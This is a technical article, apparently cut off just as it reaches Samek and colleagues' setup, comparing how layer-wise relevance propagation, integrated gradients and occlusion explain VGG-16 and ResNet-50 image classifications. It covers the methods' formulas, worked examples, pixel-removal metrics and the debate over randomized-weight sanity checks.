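# How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion Compare on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

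## The three methods, the two networks and what is being measured

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients (IG) and occlusion are methods for explaining individual decisions of an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Each method produces a heatmap, which gives every pixel or region a number called its relevance. Relevance is positive where that part of the picture counted for a class and negative where it counted against it. Heatmaps can help people check whether a network that labels dogs correctly is using the dogs or the lawns they tend to stand on, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

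The three methods give different heatmaps for the same picture, class and network. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (preprint 2020, published 2021), Samek, Montavon and colleagues ran all three on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Occlusion gave coarse regions, IG gave a dense speckle of positive and negative pixels, and LRP gave a fine-grained but mostly positive map that followed whole features of the object. A user who wants to know what the network did needs a test for deciding which heatmap to believe. The paper also measured the methods against each other on VGG-16 and on a second network, ResNet-50. The meaning of those measurements depends on what each method computes and on what counts as a good heatmap.

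In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ one of its pixels, $f(x)$ the network's output for the class in question and $R_i$ the relevance of pixel or region $i$. (A pixel really has three colour values. IG and LRP give each of them a score, and the usual practice is to add the three up.)

### Occlusion

Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. One of their pictures showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". The relevance of a patch is simply the size of the drop:

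$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot (1 - m_i))$$

Here $m_i$ is a mask that is 1 on the covered pixels and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the formula sets the covered pixels to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Occlusion runs the network on the intact image, then covers one patch at a time, runs the network again and takes the difference between the two outputs.

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a commercial service whose weights and code are private. However, it requires running the network many times. Samek and colleagues moved a 32×32-pixel patch 16 pixels at a time, which on a 224×224 image makes 13 positions in each direction, or 169 runs. Moving the same patch one pixel at a time would take more than 37,000 runs.

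The user has to choose the patch size, the step between patches (the stride) and what replaces the hidden pixels (the fill-in). These choices matter, and papers that report on "occlusion" can make noticeably different ones. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) tried grey squares of several sizes on one image, and the emphasis fell on the main subject only with the larger ones. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) tested occlusion on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with patches of 8×8 and 14×14, much smaller than those of Samek and colleagues.

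### Integrated gradients

IG starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. The gradient at the image itself can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though only $x$ could have produced the output.

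Their remedy was to average the gradient along the whole way from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance travelled is 2, so their product is 1, which equals the change in output. For an image, software blends the image into the baseline in gradual steps, takes the gradient at each step, averages those gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the difference between that pixel and its baseline value. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of that figure, and they advised users to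 check the sum each time.

Unlike occlusion, IG needs access to the network's gradients, but standard software computes these automatically, and the method works on any differentiable network.

The user's main choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended one that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal. A black image and random noise both qualify, though they thought black might give cleaner edges. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets no relevance, so with a black baseline the black parts of a black dog score zero however the network uses them. VGG-16 subtracts the average colour of the training images from every pixel, so an input of all zeros after that step is a uniform image in that average colour, not a black one.

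IG also requires choosing a path and a number of steps. A straight line from baseline to image is the obvious path, and several mathematical results single it out, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of those results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. To reduce noise in the gradients, Samek and colleagues started from five random points near the origin, took five steps from each and averaged the results. Their IG figures are therefore for this smoothed variant, not the plain version.

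### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP uses the inside of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation requirement. The relevance in every layer must add up to the same total, the output:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

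The superscript is the layer number, and layer 1 is the pixels. Bach and colleagues were explicit that this equation does not determine how to share out the total. Many ways of doing so satisfy it, and some of them give meaningless heatmaps. A complete procedure also needs an LRP rule, a formula for how a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it.

The computation begins with an ordinary run of the network, during which the software stores the activation of every neuron. At the output it keeps the score of the class in question and sets all the others to zero. Then it works backwards. Each neuron $k$ hands its relevance down to its inputs in shares, each neuron $j$ in the layer below adds up the shares that reach it, and this goes on until the pixels. In the simplest rule, LRP-0, the shares are proportional to what each input contributed on the way up, that is, its activation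 $a_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{jk}$. LRP-gamma tilts the shares towards positive contributions:

$$q_{jk} = a_j \left(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\right), \qquad R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_h q_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the tilted contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, $\max(0, w_{jk})$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the tilt. The sum in the denominator includes all inputs $h$ to neuron $k$ and the neuron's bias, a constant it adds to its inputs.

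If a neuron with no bias has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contributed +3 and −1, LRP-0 passes down relevances of 3 and −1. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive contribution counts as 3.75, the denominator becomes 2.75, and the shares are about 2.73 and −0.73. Both pairs add up to 2, but the second involves less cancellation between positive and negative amounts, which makes a visible difference over a dozen layers. LRP-epsilon, a third rule, adds a small number, epsilon, to the denominator to keep the result of the division from becoming extremely large when contributions nearly cancel. Biases and epsilon absorb a little relevance, so conservation is approximate in practice.

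Practitioners often use different LRP rules for different layers. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016, updated 2019) uses LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower convolutional layers of VGG-16, LRP-epsilon in the upper ones and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top. It uses a separate rule for the pixels, which accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. For a photograph of a castle, the network's score for "castle" was 11.0, and passing that score backwards gave positive relevance to the castle's outline and negative relevance to a traffic sign. Samek and colleagues took their rules from the 2019 overview that the tutorial accompanies. Schulz and colleagues instead used the alpha-beta family of rules, which weight positive and negative contributions separately.

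LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer, and a network that can be treated as a chain of standard operations (linear or convolutional layers, ReLUs, pooling). The user has to choose a propagation rule for each operation, but LRP then needs only one backward pass.

The results of all three methods also depend on which output is explained. A network's last layer produces raw scores, which softmax then converts into probabilities that sum to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if others fall. Samek and colleagues used LRP to show the difference on a picture of a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explained the raw "passenger car" score, both vehicles had positive relevance. When they explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative, because evidence for a locomotive lowers the probability of a passenger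 car.

### VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Both networks sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. Both normally take an input of 224×224 pixels, so a heatmap contains scores for 50,176 pixels.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16 in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* as a plain stack of layers with 138 million weights. It has 13 convolutional layers, each of which slides 3×3 filters over its input and is followed by a ReLU. A max-pooling layer follows each of the five groups of convolutions and keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square. Together, the five pooling layers shrink the grid from 224×224 to 7×7. Three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below, then turn the result into class scores.

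ResNet-50 is deeper and less regular than VGG-16. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, addressed the problem that plain networks got worse with more layers. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for one with 18. They added skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers past those layers and add it to their output, $y = F(x) + x$, so the layers only have to learn a correction $F$. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

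ResNet-50 consists of 16 such blocks with three convolutions each, plus one convolution at the start and a fully connected layer at the end. Batch normalization follows every convolution and rescales the values in each channel to a steady range. ResNet-50 shrinks the grid with one max-pooling layer near the start and then with strided convolutions, whose filters move two pixels at a time. It averages each channel over the remaining grid before the final layer.

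The architectural differences between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have no effect on how occlusion is run and little on how IG is run. But LRP has to carry relevance back through every operation in the network, and ResNet-50's skip connections and batch normalization do not fit its standard rules neatly.

Schulz and colleagues chose this pair for its contrast. Together the networks cover max-pooling and strides, shallow and deep designs, and models with and without skip connections and batch normalization, so a method tuned to one type of model is less likely to look good by accident. Pretrained weights for both are free to download, and many earlier papers on heatmaps used these networks. For these reasons they are still standard test networks, although they are a decade out of date as classifiers.

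### What counts as a good heatmap

A heatmap is faithful if its scores reflect what the network's output depends on. Samek and colleagues ask that it represent the decision "reliably and comprehensively". A heatmap could correctly mark a few pixels that the output depends on and still not be comprehensive, because it leaves out most of the pattern the network responds to.

A heatmap is comprehensible if a person can easily read it and learn from it how the network decides. Samek and colleagues call this "human interpretability". The right amount of detail depends on the reader, since a layperson may be content with a rough visual indication where a specialist wants more. Comprehensibility can also conflict with faithfulness. A perfectly accurate heatmap might be unreadable if its 50,176 values are unrelated, and a tidy outline of the dog might misrepresent how the network decides.

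Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is generally no correct heatmap to compare with for a network trained on real photographs. Samek and colleagues note that an expert would need to understand how the network decides before drawing one, and anyone who understood that would not need the heatmap. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the rails in an image of a locomotive on a railway track. The network may be recognising locomotives by their rails, or the heatmap may be wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the heatmap.

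Hand-drawn boxes around objects do not solve this. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that they cannot show whether a heatmap has found the true cause of the decision. For example, when Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, it also gave relevance to the leaf, which may accurately reflect a network that uses context.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad heatmap from a faulty network or from side effects of altering the image, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Most other researchers continued to test heatmaps by experiment, using the network itself. If a heatmap marks the pixels that matter, removing those pixels should lower the network's output.

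### Removing pixels in order

Any test that deletes or restores pixels in the order of their relevance, and records the output as it goes, is a removal test. An early one is in Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each image into 9×9 regions, replaced the regions one after another with random values, and compared the effect with that of removing regions in random order. The general procedure goes by the name of pixel-flipping:

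1. Rank all pixels from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixel with the fill-in and run the network again.
3. Record the output, then remove the next pixel from the already damaged image.
4. Continue to the end of the ranking and plot the outputs as a curve.

In the most-relevant-first test, a heatmap counts as more faithful if the curve falls faster. Researchers average the curve over many images, and a heatmap that does no better than a random order has failed. They also run the test least-relevant-first, where a good heatmap produces a slow fall.

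Petsiuk, Das and Saenko reduced each curve to a single number, the area under it. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed, most relevant first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as the same pixels are added in the same order to an initially blank image, so higher is better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Some studies stop partway, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Scores with different cut-offs are not comparable.

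An invented network that takes a four-pixel image shows how the scores work. Pixels A and B are a dog's two ears, C is its nose and D is background. With all four pixels removed, the probability of "dog" is 0.1. It rises by 0.6 if one or both ears are visible and by 0.2 if the nose is visible. The background has no effect, so the probability for the intact image is 0.9. One heatmap ranks the pixels A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D.

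| Test and ranking | Start | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, A C B D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, A C B D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

To get the area, take the average of each pair of neighbouring outputs, add the four averages and divide by four. The heatmap that ranks both ears first has the better deletion score, 0.45 against 0.55, because the network loses the dog only when both ears are gone. The heatmap that ranks one ear and then the nose has the better insertion score, 0.75 against 0.70, because those two pixels are enough to bring the full probability back. So even with four pixels and no noise, the two scores can disagree about which heatmap is more faithful. (An insertion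 curve read from right to left is the curve for removing the least relevant pixels first, provided the fill-in is the same.)

Occlusion with one-pixel patches would give yet another result on this network. Covering either ear alone changes nothing, so both ears would get a relevance of zero and only the nose would stand out. Occlusion resembles a removal test, but it restores each patch before covering the next, whereas a removal test leaves earlier removals in place.

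The invented example also leaves out that a network needs a value at every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else. The 2015 test used random values, and Samek and colleagues later used inpainting, which fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. With any replacement, the altered image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output might fall for that reason alone. A steep curve would then be poor evidence that the heatmap had highlighted the right pixels.

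## What theory predicts, and the test with randomized weights

Comparing the methods' formulas avoids the problem of altered images. Occlusion, IG and LRP give identical heatmaps on simple networks, and where they begin to differ helps explain why their heatmaps look so different on VGG-16.

### Where the methods agree

For a linear model without a bias, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, all three methods give pixel $i$ the relevance $w_i x_i$, as Samek and colleagues note. One-pixel occlusion sets the pixel to zero, which lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. IG from an all-zero baseline averages the gradient, which is $w_i$ everywhere, and multiplies it by the pixel's change from the baseline, $x_i$. LRP-0 distributes the output in proportion to each pixel's contribution, which is again $w_i x_i$.

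ReLU networks without biases keep part of this simplicity. If we multiply every pixel by the same positive number, every activation grows by that factor and no ReLU switches on or off. The gradient is therefore the same all the way from the all-zero image to the real one, and averaging it along that line changes nothing. IG from zero reduces to gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

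LRP-0 arrives at the same formula from the other end of the network. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Putting this into the LRP-0 rule cancels the activations and leaves

$$c_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, c_k$$

where the sum runs over the neurons $k$ whose ReLU is on. This is also how software computes gradients backwards through a ReLU network, so at the pixels the factor $c_i$ is simply the gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for LRP-epsilon (epsilon has to be negligibly small), and their result also covers ReLU networks with biases. IG has no such guarantee once there are biases, because a ReLU can then switch on or off somewhere along the path.

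One-pixel occlusion can differ from gradient times input even on a single ReLU. For $f = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at the point $(2, 1)$, the output is 1 and gradient times input gives 2 and −1. Occlusion gives 1 and −1, because setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, where the ReLU stops it from going negative, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it from 1 to 2.

The agreement between IG and LRP-0 is of limited use, because gradient times input usually gives a poor heatmap on a deep network. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed far faster than the output itself, an effect called gradient shattering. A heatmap built on one gradient is therefore noisy, and they gave this as their reason for not integrating along the straight line from zero. They started the IG paths from five random points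 instead, so that the gradient varies along each path and some of the noise averages out.

LRP-gamma also smooths the gradient, but it does so inside the network and in a single backward pass. With $\gamma$ above zero, the equation for the factors $c_j$ becomes a softened version of the gradient calculation that gives positive weights more influence. Occlusion with 32×32 patches departs from the one-pixel formula because it removes about a thousand pixels together and so measures their joint effect. The equivalences therefore no longer hold for the versions that people use in practice.

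### A worked example

A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons is enough to separate the methods:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

For non-negative pixels, the output equals $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then saturates, staying at 1 however much the input increases. The invented dog detector responded to ears in the same way, with the same output for one ear as for two. At $(1, 1)$, the first hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 1, so the output is $2 - 1 = 1$.

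When one-pixel occlusion sets $x_1$ to zero, the output is still 1, so $x_1$ gets a relevance of 0. The same is true of $x_2$.

IG moves both pixels together from 0 to 1. Their sum reaches 1 halfway along, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The gradient averages 0.5, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5.

LRP-0 starts with the output's relevance of 1. The hidden neurons contributed +2 and −1, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first neuron splits its 2 equally, giving each pixel 1. The second neuron had inputs of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, which add up to 1, so each pixel receives the full −1 and the bias receives +1. Each pixel's total is $1 - 1 = 0$, and all the relevance goes to the bias.

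LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ counts the first neuron's contribution as 2.5 instead of 2. The denominator becomes $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$, and the hidden neurons receive about 1.67 and −0.67. The first passes 0.83 to each pixel. In the second, each pixel's contribution counts as 1.25 and the bias still counts as −1, so each pixel receives $1.25/1.5$ of −0.67, or −0.56. That leaves about 0.28 per pixel. For any $\gamma$, the result is

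$$R_1 = R_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1 + 2\gamma)^2}\right)$$

| Method | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Absorbed by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel occlusion | 0 | 0 | does not apply |
| IG from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | does not apply |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| LRP-gamma, very large $\gamma$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

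Occlusion's zeros are correct even though IG gives 0.5, because removing either pixel alone leaves the output unchanged. Ancona and colleagues showed that one-pixel occlusion is also an averaged gradient, taken along a path on which one pixel changes while the others stay at full value. In the example, that path runs from a sum of 1 to a sum of 2, where the function is flat. IG's path starts at a sum of 0, so it includes the slope. Occluding both pixels with one patch would also cross the slope, and would give the patch a relevance of 1.

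No pair of scores can predict the effect of every possible removal for this function, because both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues named the general requirement Sensitivity-n. It requires the relevances of any set of $n$ pixels to add up to the drop in output caused by removing them. They proved that the methods compared here (with LRP-epsilon standing for LRP) can meet this requirement for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

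They also gave an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, which is indirect evidence about VGG-16. On an image of a zero, deleting the pixels that one-pixel occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, IG's ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion was better at describing the effect of each pixel on its own and IG at capturing the effect of pixels acting together. A removal test can therefore favour either method depending on how many pixels it removes.

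The example matters even more for LRP, because changing one parameter moves its result from 0 to 0.5. A study that reports a result for "LRP" without giving the rule omits something as important as IG's baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly traces many known failures of explanation methods, including saturation, to choices that papers leave unstated.

A large $\gamma$ has a drawback, though. LRP-gamma reaches 0.5 by giving the second hidden neuron less and less relevance, although that neuron is the reason the output stopped at 1. In the limit, the neuron receives no relevance, and the rule becomes the alpha-beta rule with alpha 1 and beta 0, which some papers call the z-plus rule. It passes relevance only along positive contributions. The main theoretical objection to LRP is to this rule.

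### How positive-only rules lose information

The objection comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*. For a given image, one backward step of LRP multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix of shares, and the whole pass multiplies it by a chain of them. No share is negative under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of one fixed vector. The pattern that reaches the input is then the same whatever relevances start at the output, and only its size or sign can change.

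Two neurons per layer are enough to see how this happens. Suppose that in every layer the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another class with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference in first neuron |
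|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

The difference shrinks to 30% of its previous size in each layer, so after ten layers it is about six millionths of its original size. With negative shares, the difference may not shrink. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance to one neuron below and −50% to the other, the difference would double in each layer.

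Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They inserted pairs of random relevance vectors near the top of the network, passed them down through the layers, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With alpha 1 and beta 0, the similarity rose to at least 0.99. The common setting of alpha 2 and beta 1 also converged, even though it allows some negative shares. Alpha 5 and beta 4 converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Even larger values avoided convergence but gave noisy heatmaps. Within this family of rules, the cancellation between positive and negative shares that preserves information about the class also makes the heatmap hard to read.

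Sixt and colleagues used a picture of a cat and a dog to compare the alpha-1-beta-0 heatmaps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the absolute differences summed over the whole image came to 0.000371. A user would therefore have seen practically the same explanation for both classes. They suggest that few people had noticed this problem because most test images contain a single object, and because it is easy to blame the network for an odd heatmap.

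The proof does not apply to every version of LRP. It does not apply to LRP-0, which amounts to gradient times input, because gradients do not converge in this way. It also does not apply to IG, which uses gradients, or to occlusion, which uses only the outputs. LRP-gamma with a moderate $\gamma$ is not covered either, because it keeps negative shares, but it approaches the rule that fails as $\gamma$ grows.

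Mixtures of rules fall in between. Sixt and colleagues tried LRP-0 in the fully connected layers with alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 the heatmap responded to changes at the top of the network, but mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole areas, while the fine detail kept its structure. On ResNet-50 the problem remained. That network averages over its final 7×7 grid, so the backward pass begins with the same pattern at every position. The grid is also so small that a few 3×3 filters mix all the positions together. Samek and colleagues used a similar mixture, but with LRP-gamma and LRP-epsilon in the convolutional layers, so this result can't simply be transferred to theirs.

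### The randomized-weight test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a practical test for this kind of failure. If a heatmap is meant to explain what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In the main version of the test, the experimenter randomizes one layer after another, from the top down, until no learned weights are left, and compares a new heatmap with the original after each step. Another version randomizes only one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

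The result depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank by score, with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window and equals 1 when they are identical. Their ImageNet network was Inception v3, so their findings are indirect evidence about VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

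Plain gradient maps changed as soon as the upper layers were random. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way down, showed no change at all. (Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept those maps identical for the early layers, though the method also failed in their own tests when they randomized the upper layers.)

A bird was still recognizable in its IG heatmap after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the image's difference from the baseline, so the image's structure remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a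 real explanation, and they showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some heatmaps.

They did not run LRP directly. Schulz and colleagues did, on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images, using SSIM to measure how similar the heatmaps stayed to the originals. IG's similarity dropped by more than 0.4, while LRP's heatmaps stayed similar even when a large part of the network was random. Schulz and colleagues concluded that LRP did not explain the network's prediction faithfully, although their removal tests had ranked LRP above IG on the same network.

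The LRP rule in that experiment matters but is a little unclear. The text gives alpha 0, beta −1 and epsilon 5, while the results table lists beta as 1. Under the usual convention that alpha minus beta equals 1, the values in the text describe a rule that passes relevance only along negative contributions. The shares of relevance would then all have the same sign, so the argument about non-negative matrices would apply to this rule too. On either reading, the rule differs greatly from the combination of LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma that Samek and colleagues used. The experiment had no LRP result for ResNet-50 because the software did not support skip connections.

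Schulz and colleagues also found that randomizing the weights could reverse the signs of the whole LRP map. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. This makes sense for testing whether the pattern has changed, but a map in which evidence for a class had become evidence against it could count as nearly unchanged.

### Replies to the test

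In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a contradiction that also appears in the results of Schulz and colleagues. On the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with ResNet-50 among the networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat IG in a removal test that replaced patches with blurred ones, but did worse than IG when the weights were randomized. Both sides have a stake in this dispute, because Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek helped to introduce LRP, and Sixt and Landgraf also worked on the competing method that Schulz and colleagues proposed.

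Part of their reply concerns SSIM. For each window of two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares their average values by a term that compares their patterns. The pattern term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C}$$

where the variance measures how much the scores within one window differ, the covariance measures whether the two windows rise and fall together, and $C$ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, this fraction nearly vanishes and the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would get an almost perfect score. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and IG retains some of that noise, a large drop for IG may partly reflect a noisy heatmap. The test can't separate the two causes.

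Binder and colleagues also argued that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot either, and the lake should have low relevance both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the paper's formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weaker group contributes more when the weights above them are random.

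They illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12. They used LRP-gamma in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1.0 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. This combination is much closer to the practice of Samek and colleagues than the rule Schulz and colleagues tested. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out in the heatmaps both before and after randomization, while grass and water remained faint. On ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they randomized a single convolutional layer near the top. The class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals because the skip connection carried most of the signal around the randomized layer. The LRP heatmap barely changed, as one would want if the network's behaviour had barely changed.

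These arguments explain why some similarity is legitimate, but not how much. The VGG-16 pictures also support Adebayo and colleagues' worry, since a viewer could find the LRP heatmap of a largely random network convincing. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the heatmap, but they recommend the test only for detecting whether it does, and advise against ranking methods by the size of the change.

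Another criticism is that the test's outcome depends on what the network was trained to do. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. A good heatmap should highlight that object, while a random network's heatmap should not favour it. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test. The object in an ordinary ImageNet photograph tends to stand out whatever the network has learned, so part of the original failure may come from the images. This evidence is only indirect for this report, because it comes from other explanation methods and specially built tasks.

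In the most recent of these studies, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) dispute both sides' explanations. They argue that discarding negative terms aligns the backward signal with the activations in each layer and finally with the image itself. They say this happens even with random weights, and that the heatmap therefore shows which parts of the input reached the decision, not how much each part mattered. All their LRP results use the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

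They tested the theory on VGG-16 by setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The heatmaps lost much more of their content than when they made the weights random. They take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, whose theory they read as predicting no response to any change in the upper layers. But the theorem excludes certain matrices, including those with a column of zeros in the limit, and zeroing nearly all the weights could easily produce such matrices.

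In the other experiment, they sent relevance down from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of those above zero. Starting from the higher layers gave the same heatmap in both cases, which counts against the idea that large activations explain everything. Sixt and colleagues would also predict this result, because in their account any starting pattern leads to the same heatmap after enough layers. The experiments therefore weaken Binder and colleagues' explanation more than they weaken the original objection.

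### How much of the objection survives

The case against the alpha-1-beta-0 rule is strong. The replies mainly address randomized networks, but the cat and spaniel heatmaps came from one trained network with its weights intact. Neither noise in IG nor structure left over in a randomized network can explain why the two classes received nearly the same heatmap. A good removal score would not answer the objection either, because in a photograph with one main object, a method can find the pixels that matter to almost any class and still be unable to tell the classes apart.

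The claim that IG is more faithful than LRP because its similarity dropped further is much weaker. It relies on a measure on which noisier heatmaps do better, and on a single LRP rule that few would now choose for VGG-16. IG passes the test in the limited sense that Binder and colleagues allow, provided one keeps the signs. Occlusion is less of a concern because it computes its scores directly from the network's outputs, so any change in the weights that alters those outputs can alter the heatmap.

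For the LRP rules that Samek and colleagues used, the question is still partly open. LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 lets class information into the heatmap, and the rules in the lower layers keep some negative shares. But those rules still favour positive contributions, which may limit how much the upper layers can change the fine detail. ResNet-50 calls for more caution, because it has only one fully connected layer and mixed rules failed on it in tests by Sixt and colleagues. A direct check would be to compute heatmaps for two classes in the same image, using exactly the rules from the comparison, and see whether the heatmaps differ.

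## The direct comparison by Samek and colleagues

Samek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the three methods compare, testing them on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The experiment is part of their long review of explanation methods, whose preprint was titled *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020). They report the results of a pixel-flipping test, running speeds, and, as a rough measure of comprehensibility, file sizes.

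### How they set up the methods

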